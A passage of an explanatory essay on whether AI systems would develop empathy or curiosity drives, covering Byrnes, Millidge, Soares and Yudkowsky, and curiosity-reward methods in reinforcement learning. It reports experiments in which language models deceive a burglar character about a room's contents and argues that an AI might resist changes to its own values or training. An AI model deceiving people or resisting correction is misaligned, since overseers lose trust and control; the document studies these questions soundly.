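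### Generalising before and after the reward

Byrnes agrees that human empathy lasts. His explanation depends on whether a resemblance between two situations takes effect before or after the brain issues a reward. In his spider example, once the spider has gone behind the sofa, thinking about it involves many of the same concepts as seeing it, but the brain's innate detector no longer responds.

If the resemblance takes effect only after the reward, or "downstream" of it, your estimate of how bad things are spreads from the visible spider to the hidden one. But the hidden spider brings no penalty of its own, so your brain gradually corrects the estimate.

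If the resemblance takes effect before the reward, or "upstream", a learned predictor feeds into the reward function. The thought of the hidden spider then brings a real penalty, so you keep avoiding the sofa.

| Where the resemblance takes effect | First thought of the hidden spider | After many such thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| After the reward | You expect a penalty and none comes | You stop minding |
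| Before the reward | You expect a penalty and it comes | You still mind |

Millidge's reward model belongs in the first row, because it only estimates rewards. The sympathy circuit that Byrnes proposes belongs in the second.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes says that getting a reward merely by thinking is normal for people but absent from most research on reinforcement learning. For example, you might puzzle over a remark from someone important, realise an hour later that it was a compliment, and only then feel pleased. A programmer could give an AI a predictor of this kind, but the predictor would itself have to be exempt from correction, or it would soon learn to ignore hidden spiders too. The programmer would therefore have to decide when it should learn and what it should respond to, so the resulting empathy would no longer come from general learning alone.

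### Why other people's pain can be pleasant

People also enjoy the suffering of those they dislike, which is hard to explain by overlap alone. In the discussion under *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Byrnes imagines that Alice has stolen his kettle and burns her fingers on it. He would be pleased, even if she were alone and never saw anyone again. His pleasure depends on how he believes she feels, but it is the opposite of his reaction to burning his own fingers. The resemblance between the two burns could turn a reward of −10 for his own into −5 or −1 for hers, but it couldn't make the reward positive.

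Millidge suggests that the brain passes the signal to another region, which checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and returns a positive or negative reward. On this view, evolution or learning can build many social emotions from overlap. In a study he cites, the brains of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents first responded to people on both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side. Millidge concludes that the suppression must be learned, because evolution couldn't have encoded in advance who would be on which side.

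The early response in that study fits his view well, since these teenagers had years to learn that a stranger's pain didn't affect them, and they still reacted to it. But an evolved circuit that responds to people in general would produce the same early response, so the study can't be used to choose between his view and Byrnes's. Suppression also explains indifference to other people's pain better than it explains delight in it.

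The friend-or-enemy check makes Millidge's account seem much like Byrnes's. The check has to detect that the feeling belongs to someone else and issue real reward on that basis. Byrnes asked how the region would do this, which is the question he is trying to answer in his own research. Another commenter argued that training would remove any empathy strong enough to change an AI's plans. Millidge partly agreed, and said that the AI's eventual social behaviour would depend on its reward function and training data, which is a much weaker claim than that an AI will be kind by default.

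### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

If self-other overlap tends to lose its effect, developers could try to strengthen it. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues did this with three language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They took the idea from neuroscience studies, which found that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between their brain responses to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less.

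In the test, the model shares a house with a burglar called Bob. One room contains a cheap object and the other an expensive one. The model is told that it wants to steal the expensive object, that Bob wants it too, and that Bob has asked where it is. Sending him to the wrong room counts as deception.

For training, Carauleanu and colleagues wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. They ran both prompts through the model and compared the activity at one chosen layer of the network:

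loss = average of (activity for self − activity for Bob)²

They then adjusted the model to reduce this difference. The procedure never marks an answer as right or wrong. They repeated it five times for each model with different random settings, and tested each adjusted model on 250 scenarios with rooms and objects that had not appeared in training.

| | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
|---|---|---|---|
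| Deceptive answers before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| With an instruction to be honest, no training | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After overlap training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| General ability (MT-Bench, out of 10), before and after | 7.26, 7.3 | 8.81, 8.4 | 8.96, 8.5 |

The models lost little general ability and could still tell themselves from Bob. In a separate test, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. Mistral and Gemma still got every case right, while CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100 to 95.2 per cent.

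The effect carried over to some new situations. In a treasure hunt that the training didn't cover, deception fell from about 100 per cent to zero in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived Bob almost every time. The workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reported a different fall for Mistral in the main experiment, from 95.2 to 15.9 per cent. Both drops were large, but Mistral's starting rate seems to depend on details of the set-up.

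It is less clear that overlap reduced the deception. For the language models, Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method only with instructing the models to be honest. They didn't compare it with ordinary training on honest answers, or with training that made the models process two unrelated kinds of prompt more similarly. In Gemma, deception fell by 90 points, but their main measure of overlap across the network didn't change. They did find more overlap in a different set of layers.

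The experiment also doesn't show that the model has empathy. If you want to steal an espresso machine and have to recommend a room to yourself, you will name the one with the machine, so training the model to handle Bob's question in the same way pushes it towards the true answer, whether or not it cares what happens to Bob. One of the honest answers that Carauleanu and colleagues give as an example continues: "The plastic fork in the bedroom is a decoy to mislead others." A better test of empathy would separate honesty from kindness, for example by letting the model give up something of its own to spare Bob an injury when nobody has asked it a question.

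Treating people exactly like yourself can also be unkind. An assistant that orders lunch for a user with a nut allergy must remember that the user's needs differ from its own. Carauleanu and colleagues recognise that many tasks depend on such distinctions and propose adding a training term to preserve these distinctions.

They included a term of that kind in a second experiment, in which two simple agents moved around a space containing a goal and a trap. Only the blue agent had information about which was which, and the red agent followed the blue one. The researchers first rewarded blue for luring red into the trap, then added overlap training without changing that reward. Blue then moved much more like an agent that had never been rewarded for deception.

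In this experiment, however, "self" meant that red was out of sight and "other" meant that red was in view, so overlap training taught blue's network to respond much the same whether red was there or not. Taking less notice of a companion will make an agent worse at luring it into a trap without making the agent care more about it.

### How to test for unforced empathy

Both experiments imposed overlap from outside, so they can't show whether empathy arises and survives by itself. Testing Millidge's claim would require an agent whose reward depends only on what happens to itself. It would live among similar agents that sometimes got hurt, and their injuries must not reduce its reward. The other agents would also have to be unable to return favours, or a selfish agent would have a reason to help them.

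As the agent learned, researchers would measure how accurately it told its own injuries from other agents' injuries, and how much reward it would give up to prevent another agent's injury. Byrnes's account predicts that this amount would fall towards zero as the agent got better at telling the injuries apart. If Millidge is right that general learning is enough, the amount should level off above zero. The agent would have to keep learning throughout so that any mistaken concern could be corrected.

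Repeating the test with larger and more capable agents would also be useful. Millidge suggests that they might extend empathy more widely because they generalise better, but that they might also draw finer distinctions. If the second effect is stronger, empathy that comes from general learning would weaken as AI improves.

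## The view that neither drive carries over, only its useful effects

Byrnes and Millidge disagree about where an AI's empathy would come from, but each describes a way an AI could have some. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that a very capable AI would need human drives, including curiosity. They expect it to work out what a drive is useful for and do that without having the drive.

### Behaviour without the drive

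Soares often meets people who think an AI must be curious, because a mind without curiosity couldn't learn. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, he compares this to the belief that an AI must have a survival instinct. Without feeling anything like fear, a robot sent to fetch coffee could reject any plan that involves walking in front of a truck, simply because such plans end without coffee.

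He thinks the same is true of curiosity. An AI with difficult goals will probably have to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it has an explanation. It could do so without having a curiosity drive or valuing discovery for its own sake. He doesn't rule out that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human instinct, but he denies that it would have to.

One commenter on his essay argued that an AI might not need all of the behaviour. A kitten plays because it has to learn to pounce before its life depends on it, and nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into a kitten. A company making robot cats could train one controller and copy it into every new body, so its robots would not need to play. The commenter thought that curiosity also depends on how animals live. It helps an animal only if there is something useful to learn, and if the animal can remember it and lives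 long enough to benefit. A large group of robots that shared their experience could explore without any of them being curious. Each robot would act as if a different theory were certainly true, and the group would learn from the failures.

### What a piece of information is worth

Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent could replace curiosity by calculating the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do on its existing goals if it first finds something out. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they use a row of levers that give rewards as an example of the choice between exploring and using what you already know. A version with two levers is small enough to work out in full.

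Suppose an agent's only goal is to get points, and it has n pulls left on two levers. One lever always gives 5 points. The agent has never tried the other, which has a 0.3 probability of being a lever that always gives 10 points and a 0.7 probability of being one that always gives 0.

If it stays with the familiar lever, it gets 5n. If it tries the new lever first, one of two things happens:

- With probability 0.3 the lever pays 10, and the agent keeps pulling it for a total of 10n.
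- With probability 0.7 the lever pays nothing, and the agent goes back to the familiar lever for a total of 5(n − 1).

On average, trying the new lever first yields

0.3 × 10n + 0.7 × 5(n − 1) = 6.5n − 3.5

| Pulls left | Familiar lever only | New lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 100 | 500 | 646.5 |

The agent therefore explores when it has three or more pulls left, although it has no preference for novelty. After one pull of the new lever, the rewards from both levers are known, so the agent has no reason to explore again.

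The formula also separates the value of the information from the points lost in getting it. If someone told the agent what the new lever gives, the agent would average 6.5n points over its n remaining pulls, so the information is worth 1.5n. Finding out by pulling the lever loses 3.5 points on average, because there is a 70 per cent chance of wasting a pull that would have given 5. With two pulls left, the information is worth 3 points, so the agent would benefit from being told but wouldn't test the lever.

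An agent with the simplest curiosity drive behaves differently on the last pull. Suppose it gets one extra point for each point of prediction error. It predicts that the new lever will give 3 points, the average, so it will be wrong by 7 if the lever gives 10 and by 3 if the lever gives 0, for an expected bonus of 4.2. It therefore values the new lever at 3 + 4.2 = 7.2 and the familiar one at 5. It tries the new lever, even though it can't use what it learns and expects to score 2 points fewer on the task. With three or more pulls left, both agents would try the new lever, so an observer couldn't tell which was curious.

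In real life, people seldom know the probability that a piece of information will prove useful. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs there just to find out what is underneath and discovers treasure. It is hard to see what calculation would have justified digging. They answer that an AI could study many such cases and learn how often an apparently pointless investigation pays off. It might decide always to investigate strange squawking from the bathroom, but to dig up discoloured ground only when digging takes little effort, and it could revise this policy in light of the results.

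They expect such a policy to do better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts. The mathematics of lightning is far more useful, but it bores many students.

### Why an AI might give up its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation. In the lever example, the drive left the agent 2 points worse off on its last pull, so an agent that cared only about points would do better without it. A drive can also distract an agent with activities, such as puzzle games, that serve none of its other purposes.

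An AI without the drive would have no reason to add one. People open car doors to get in and out of cars. A drug that made opening them delightful wouldn't get anyone to the shops faster, and some people might keep opening and closing the door instead of going anywhere. Likewise, a chess player can protect pawns without being fond of them, and will probably play better that way. Byrnes similarly points out that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays very well without a built-in drive to keep its queen.

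Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI wouldn't necessarily want curiosity for the pleasure of it. They give the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It can correctly predict that if it rebuilt itself to pursue happiness, its future self would be glad of the change. But that future self would make fewer cubes, so the AI doesn't rebuild itself.

The same reasoning limits their prediction that an AI would replace its curiosity with a calculation. An AI that had come to value discovery for its own sake would make fewer of the discoveries it values if it did this, so it should refuse, just as the cube-maker refuses happiness. An AI would give up its curiosity only if it didn't mind losing it, as a smoker might be glad to lose the craving for cigarettes. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this exception, and consider the calculation the most likely outcome for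 a superintelligence but not a certain one. They are more confident that AIs won't care about curiosity in its particular human form.

### Novelty without boredom

Yudkowsky had made the same argument about novelty in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). Any rational agent has to divide its efforts between using the best method it knows and looking for a better one. He argues that boredom is only one way to do this, so a rational agent need not get bored.

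Human boredom is selective. People don't get bored with breathing, but they would get bored with playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever, even if the colours changed slightly each time. Yudkowsky thinks people want a steady trickle of new things to learn. Evolution may have given them this desire because exploring was useful, but they now do it for its own sake.

An AI that wanted only paperclips would also look for better ways to make them, but as it found fewer improvements, it would spend less time thinking and more time repeating the best method it had found. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* has a similar example about an AI that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend its first million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible kind, and then turn all the other galaxies into the tastiest one. It would know that a human would find this boring but wouldn't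 care.

These examples depend on a world that stays the same. If the payouts of the two levers changed over time, the agent's information would go out of date, and the agent would sometimes calculate that it was worth checking again. An AI in a changing world might therefore keep exploring indefinitely without any taste for novelty.

Some people may not fit Yudkowsky's description of human boredom either. One reader of his 2009 essay objected that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that the novelty they do want, such as a new car, is mostly about status.

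### Learning before it can calculate

The agent in the lever example had a large advantage. It already knew that there was a second lever, and it knew the chance that the lever was good. If p is the probability that the agent assigns to the good outcome, it explores only when

n > (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.3, trying the new lever is worthwhile if at least three pulls remain. If the agent wrongly believes that p is 0.01, it will try the lever only if at least a hundred remain. With 50 pulls left, it would ignore the lever and miss an average gain of 71.5 points. It would also never discover its mistake, because only pulling the lever could reveal it.

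Byrnes thinks a learner that starts from nothing needs a curiosity drive early in training, because it doesn't even know what a lever is. But he agrees that a capable AI could investigate things purely as a means to its goals. He thinks developers could plausibly switch the drive off without making the AI less capable, once it was intelligent enough and understood itself well enough.

Byrnes is therefore describing how an AI learns, and Soares is describing what it needs once it is capable, so both could be right. Byrnes counts curiosity among the drives needed for general intelligence, but that doesn't have to mean the AI will stay curious.

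A young learner might manage with something simpler than curiosity. The commenter who described the robot cats pointed out that random exploration works surprisingly well. If the lever agent chose at random on one turn in ten and otherwise pulled the lever it rated highest, it would have about a 92 per cent chance of trying the new lever within 50 pulls, however low its initial estimate of that lever.

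Random exploration does much worse when a reward comes only after a long series of correct choices. An agent that has to choose correctly between two doors 20 times in a row will succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. A reward for reaching an unfamiliar room would give it something to learn from along the way. So Byrnes's argument is strongest for an AI that starts with no knowledge and rarely receives a reward for its task.

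People keep their curiosity long after they have learned to plan. Byrnes suggests that this is because planning alone often doesn't motivate them. People with conditions that prevent them from feeling pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know they will suffer for it later. Similarly, someone may know that learning a skill would be useful and still not do it. Byrnes doesn't expect advanced AI to have this weakness, so it would have less need for drives that make useful things feel worthwhile in themselves.

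### When an early drive outlasts its use

Even if developers switched off a curiosity reward, the AI might keep the values it had learned while the reward was on. Humans are a partial precedent. Yudkowsky compares people's love of novelty to their enjoyment of sex, which continues when they use birth control. In both cases, evolution favoured something because it was useful, and people came to want it for its own sake.

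*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that seeking information is so important for learning that it may have acquired a value of its own "through evolution or development". If this can happen during development, within a single lifetime, an AI might acquire the same value during training. But the suggestion is about living things, and it isn't evidence that any machine has acquired this value.

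Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information, but they expect these to look very different from human curiosity. The details seem likely to differ, but an AI that sought out surprises for their own sake would still have much of what Byrnes means by a curiosity drive, even if it felt no wonder. The disagreement is partly about how closely a machine's motive has to resemble the human one to count as the same.

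Byrnes would expect the learned value to fade without the reward. But an AI that valued discovery and could control its own training might prevent this, just as the cube-maker would resist losing its interest in cubes.

Elon Musk hopes that curiosity would make an AI protect people. When he launched his company xAI, Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He was still recommending building curiosity into AI in October 2026, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of a podcast interview. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he argued that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots and would lose the chance to see how humans develop. Patel objected that the AI might turn people into something more interesting. Musk acknowledged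 in the interview that he was talking about probabilities, not certainties. In response to this kind of argument, Soares says that keeping humans around isn't the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive. Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) suggests that an AI could scan everyone and study simulations instead, and points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive would make an AI less safe because it would compete with concern for people. He wouldn't want an AI to hesitate to rescue him from a burning house because it was curious how people behave when they are on fire. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desire Musk has in mind. These objections are convincing, because finding people interesting would give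 an AI no reason to keep them free or healthy.

### Exploring for gain and cooperating for gain

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument also applies to social drives. An AI doesn't need a sense of fairness to see that cheating would lose it trading partners. Byrnes similarly says that an ideal planner could get all the selfish benefits of Approval Reward, the drive to be liked and admired, by imitating it only when that was useful.

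Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) describes an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and that is not yet powerful enough to ignore people. It studies them as it would any complicated machine and does whatever will make them well disposed towards it, which might include smiling. It could predict them with a separate model, so it wouldn't need to feel what they feel or put itself in their place.

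Both kinds of behaviour can therefore be instrumental, but the results are different. Suppose an agent and its partner share 10 points in each round, 5 each. In any round the agent can take all 10, but the partner will then refuse to play again. If the agent wants only points and the partner doesn't see it coming, its best plan over n rounds is to share until the last round and then take everything:

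5(n − 1) + 10 = 5n + 5

Now suppose the agent also has the inequity aversion from the coin game, which subtracts one point from its score for each point of difference. It behaves the same as the agent without this aversion until the last round, when it still shares, because sharing scores 5 and taking everything would score 10 − 10 = 0.

In the lever game, the agents with and without the drive could also differ at the end. But what the agent learned about the lever was equally true whether it had explored out of curiosity or for points, and the agent without curiosity did better on the task. In the sharing game, the agent without the social drive also does better for itself, but its partner ends up with nothing. An agent still learns when it explores only for gain, but if gain is its only reason to cooperate, it has no reason to continue when the gain stops.

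Soares and Yudkowsky expect neither drive to carry over, but their view still implies a difference between curiosity and empathy. A capable AI would get the practical benefits of curiosity for itself, because finding things out serves almost any goal. Much of the benefit of empathy goes to other people, and the AI would provide that benefit only while doing so served its own goals.

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky describes aliens without sympathy who might keep treaties because they feared reprisals. They might even cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. They would never be friends with humans, because they would see humans only as a means to an end. A superintelligent AI's reasons to cooperate might end early, since it could soon have little to gain from people or to fear from them.

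Byrnes's argument about early learning may not justify building in social drives either. A young child can't calculate the value of a good reputation or of information, so a built-in wish for approval is useful to it because it depends on the goodwill of the people around it. An AI has to explore in order to learn, but developers can keep training it whether or not it seeks their approval.

One of Soares's commenters suggested that an agent could behave kindly without having a drive to be kind or expecting anything in return, perhaps because someone had hardcoded the behaviour. Such an agent might share even in the last round. But it wouldn't choose this behaviour by calculating what served its other goals, so designers would have to specify what counts as kind in situations they hadn't foreseen.

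Yudkowsky thinks losing curiosity would be harmful. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and he thinks losing any one of them would destroy most of the value of the future. The cheesecake AI learns everything it needs to know, but it stops when further knowledge wouldn't improve the cheesecake.

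## Whether curiosity can be defined by an agent's own predictions alone

Byrnes's argument from simplicity starts from the claim that a curiosity reward needs only the agent's own predictions and observations, so a programmer can write it before the agent has learned anything. The published formulas fit that description, and none of them includes a term for another agent. But programmers who wanted useful exploration have usually had to decide much more than the formula.

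### What the formulas compare

Schmidhuber's first version, from 1990, rewarded a program for prediction error, like the robot that guesses the temperature behind a door. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains that such a program should keep moving to new situations because its predictions usually improve with practice. A familiar situation therefore earns it less and less reward, and the program gets "bored" and looks for something it can't yet predict.

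A thermometer gives one number, but a camera gives thousands, and many errors in predicting them are of no importance. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No program can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for errors in its picture of the tree could watch it indefinitely. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts a summary of the picture instead:

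1. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 288 numbers, called its features and written φ.
2. An inverse model compares the features before and after a move and guesses which move the agent made. Training improves the guess by adjusting both the inverse model and the features. A fluttering leaf gives no clue about which button the agent pressed, so the features have no reason to include it.
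3. A forward model takes the features before the move, together with the move itself, and predicts the features afterwards.
4. The agent's reward is the forward model's squared error:

reward = (η / 2) × ‖predicted φ − actual φ‖²

The double bars stand for distance, and η scales the reward. Suppose there are only two features, and the forward model predicts (1, 3) but the result is (2, 1). The squared distance is 1² + 2² = 5, so with η = 0.1 the agent receives a reward of (0.1/2) × 5 = 0.25.

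A later method doesn't predict the future at all. In random network distillation, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, one network has random settings that never change, and it converts every picture into a list of numbers. A second network learns to copy those lists, practising on the pictures the agent has seen:

reward = ‖copy − original‖²

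The numbers have no meaning, but the second network copies them well only for pictures like those it was trained on. A large error therefore indicates that the picture is unfamiliar.

The table adds learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 to correct a fault in the simple error reward.

| Reward | What the formula compares |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | The predicted observation and the actual one |
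| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | The predicted features of the next picture and the actual ones |
| Random network distillation | Two networks' outputs for the same picture |
| Learning progress | The expected error before and after the agent learns something |

None of these formulas has a term for what another agent feels, receives or thinks. The same is true of the 24 intrinsic rewards that Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) fitted into one kind of agent in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. Each reward used the agent's internal features before and after an action, the action itself and, for some methods, a private record such as a memory of recent events. Some of the 24 reward rare situations or control over the surroundings, which isn't quite curiosity, but they don't need information about other agents either.

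Other agents appear in these systems as things to predict. Pathak and colleagues mention a vehicle with another driver. The agent can't control the vehicle, but the vehicle can affect the agent, so good features should represent it. The reward would be computed the same way for the driver as for a swinging gate.

### What curious programs did in games

Pathak and colleagues tested their module in a maze of nine rooms based on the video game *Doom*. The agent got one point for finding a vest and nothing before that. When it started 270 steps away, a standard learning program without curiosity never found the vest, while the same program with the module learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious program succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, although they ran each program only three times. A version that predicted raw pixels always failed from that distance. When they replaced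 the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so the benefit didn't come just from an extra reward.

They then removed the game's own rewards. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent driven only by curiosity got through more than 30 per cent of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the game. It never got past a pit that required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, since it had no sign of anything on the other side.

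*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment without game rewards in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that the game was over. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, agents using features from an inverse model still outscored a program that pressed buttons at random. Agents using features from an untrained random network did so in 70 per cent. In a larger training run on *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent discovered 11 levels.

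In one experiment, curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in the table-tennis game *Pong*. Their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game, because longer rallies gave the agents more to be curious about. Neither agent was rewarded for helping the other, though a spectator might have called their play cooperation. The two also shared part of a network.

Random network distillation became known for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player may need hundreds of correct moves between rewards. The table compares the method's average scores with those of the same learning program when it has no curiosity reward and when it is rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen.

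| Game | No curiosity | Error in predicting the next screen | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one visited all 24. But to complete the level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones, and the agents did this only rarely, by accident. Burda and colleagues concluded that their reward was good for deciding whether to touch a nearby object but not for plans that depend on many decisions. A typical experiment took nearly two billion frames of play.

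These results are several years old and the programs are primitive by present standards, but the results are still good evidence that a reward with no social content can produce complicated behaviour. They are weaker evidence that such a reward will work in every environment, as the score of 400 suggests.

### The noisy-TV problem

An agent that is rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching anything random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows only static.

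Suppose an agent can visit a room it can learn to predict or a screen of random dots. Its prediction errors in the room are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on successive visits. Its error at the screen is always 0.5, because there is nothing to learn. Learning progress is the drop in error since the previous visit.

| Visit | Error in the room | Progress in the room | Error at the screen | Progress at the screen |
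|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | – | 0.5 | – |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose also that the agent knows what reward it will get from its next visit to each place. If it is rewarded for error, it starts in the room, where it gets 0.8. It would get only 0.4 for a second visit, so it leaves for the screen, gets 0.5 there and never returns. It has stopped exploring while its error in the room is still half its initial value. If it is rewarded for learning progress, it gets 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for successive returns to the room and would get nothing at the screen.

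The progress rewards add up to 0.7, which is the first error minus the last. The agent therefore can't get more total reward from a place than its original error there, however often it returns. An error-seeking agent, by contrast, would get a reward of 0.5 on every visit to the screen.

The problem occurs in practice too. To make Atari games less predictable, researchers often have the software occasionally repeat the player's last move. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent that tried to predict the next screen went back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway, it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through, so it kept receiving a reward there. This helps to explain why it scored lower than an agent with no curiosity at all.

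Good features can remove some of the noise. When Pathak and colleagues covered 40 per cent of the agent's view in the *Doom* maze with static, their module still reached a perfect score, since nothing the agent did affected the static. But Burda and colleagues put a television in another maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel, so its own choices affected the noise. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually found the goal.

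Schmidhuber saw the problem in 1991 and proposed learning progress as the solution. He gave his program a second module, which estimated how large the world model's error was likely to be in each situation. The reward was the change in that estimate:

reward = expected error before learning − expected error after learning

He tested the program in a small artificial world with 100 states, some of which responded predictably and some at random. The error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the program soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could still improve.

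*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) restates the idea in terms of data compression. An agent that discovers a pattern can describe the same observations more briefly, and its reward is the number of bits saved. A dark room is boring because the agent can already describe it in very few bits, and static is boring because no amount of study will shorten its description. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would have earned a large reward, since one short formula covers a great many falling objects.

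### What learning progress costs to measure

Prediction error comes free with each observation, but learning progress compares two versions of the agent. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), the standard formula is

reward = log p(what happened | new model) − log p(what happened | old model)

where p is the probability that each model gave to the event. If the old model gave it a probability of 0.2 and the new one gives it 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. To calculate this, the program has to go back to an event that it has already learned from and test itself again.

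Testing a model on one event isn't enough, because it may improve on today's observation while getting worse at yesterday's. Schmidhuber (2010) says in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that, in theory, the old and new models should both be tested on everything the agent has ever observed. The computation needed for each test then grows in proportion to the agent's age. An agent with a million observations would need two million predictions to work out one reward. Practical programs, including Schmidhuber's own, check only part of the history. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, which is one reason they worked on better features instead.

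A more recent method measures learning progress with much less computation. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train a second network to predict how wrong the previous version of the world model would have been, so the program doesn't have to run the old model again. The agent's reward is that prediction minus the current model's error, with both errors on a logarithmic scale. The second network also averages out random variation in the error. At a screen showing random noise, the error might be 0.6 on one visit and 0.4 on the next, which would look like progress if the program just subtracted the second error from the first.

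Hou and colleagues tested their method in a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit. When nothing in the maze was random, a rival method did very slightly better. When one wall showed static, or when standing still produced a random photograph, their method visited the most places. They also used a simple driving task in which one action replaced the agent's true observation with random numbers. The table shows how much of the task's range of positions and speeds three of the programs covered.

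| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error with inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The method from Pathak and colleagues lost most of its coverage once the agent could produce noise itself. Learning progress lost little, but it did worse than both other methods when there was no noise. Its lead over the disagreement method in the noisy version is also uncertain, because the results for learning progress varied a lot over only five runs.

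The logarithmic scale can change how an agent behaves. In the room from the example, the error halves on each visit, so the method would give a reward of about 0.69 every time instead of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. A further halving, from 0.1 to 0.05, would earn the same reward. An agent rewarded for the absolute drop in error would soon move on, while one rewarded on the logarithmic scale might stay to refine its predictions about minor details such as the wallpaper.

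So "learning progress" has no single formula. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that even a falling error is only a proxy for it. A network's error can stay level or rise before an improvement shows, and a reward based on the change in error would register this as no learning or as forgetting. The paper instead proposes measuring changes inside the network. These changes can still be measured from the agent alone, but the method is less simple than the one-line rule that made curiosity look easy.

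Randomness can distract an agent even when the agent understands it perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an imaginary machine with an alarm that will ring once at an unknown time or never. When the agent starts the machine, it can either run an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, which leaves the machine's display off, or keep the display, which responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds for the display, so it learns nothing by watching it.

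Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent would always skip the inspection if it maximised surprise, maximised its influence over what it sees next, or sought rare observations for long enough. Some rewards for changing one's beliefs also fail, because an agent can earn more reward by learning a little in several stages than by learning everything at once. Rewarding total information gain, with later gains counting as much as earlier ones, avoids these mistakes when the agent is working out which of a finite number of possible worlds it is in. The proofs show that a formula can depend entirely on an agent's own predictions and still reward the wrong thing. They concern perfect maximisers, so they don't show how often a trained agent would make the same mistakes.

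### What designers still have to choose

A sceptic could say that the formulas look simple only because people make the difficult choices outside them, when they select the features, units and environments.

A designer who rewards prediction errors still has to decide which errors to reward, and the choice of features clearly matters. In the no-reward study, agents that predicted raw pixels did badly in every environment. Burda and colleagues say good features should be compact, keep the important information and stay stable while the agent learns, but none of the kinds they tried was certain to have all three properties. In *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a simulated robot study, adding the world model's prediction error to a reward for visual errors helped the robot's visual model learn faster and more accurately.

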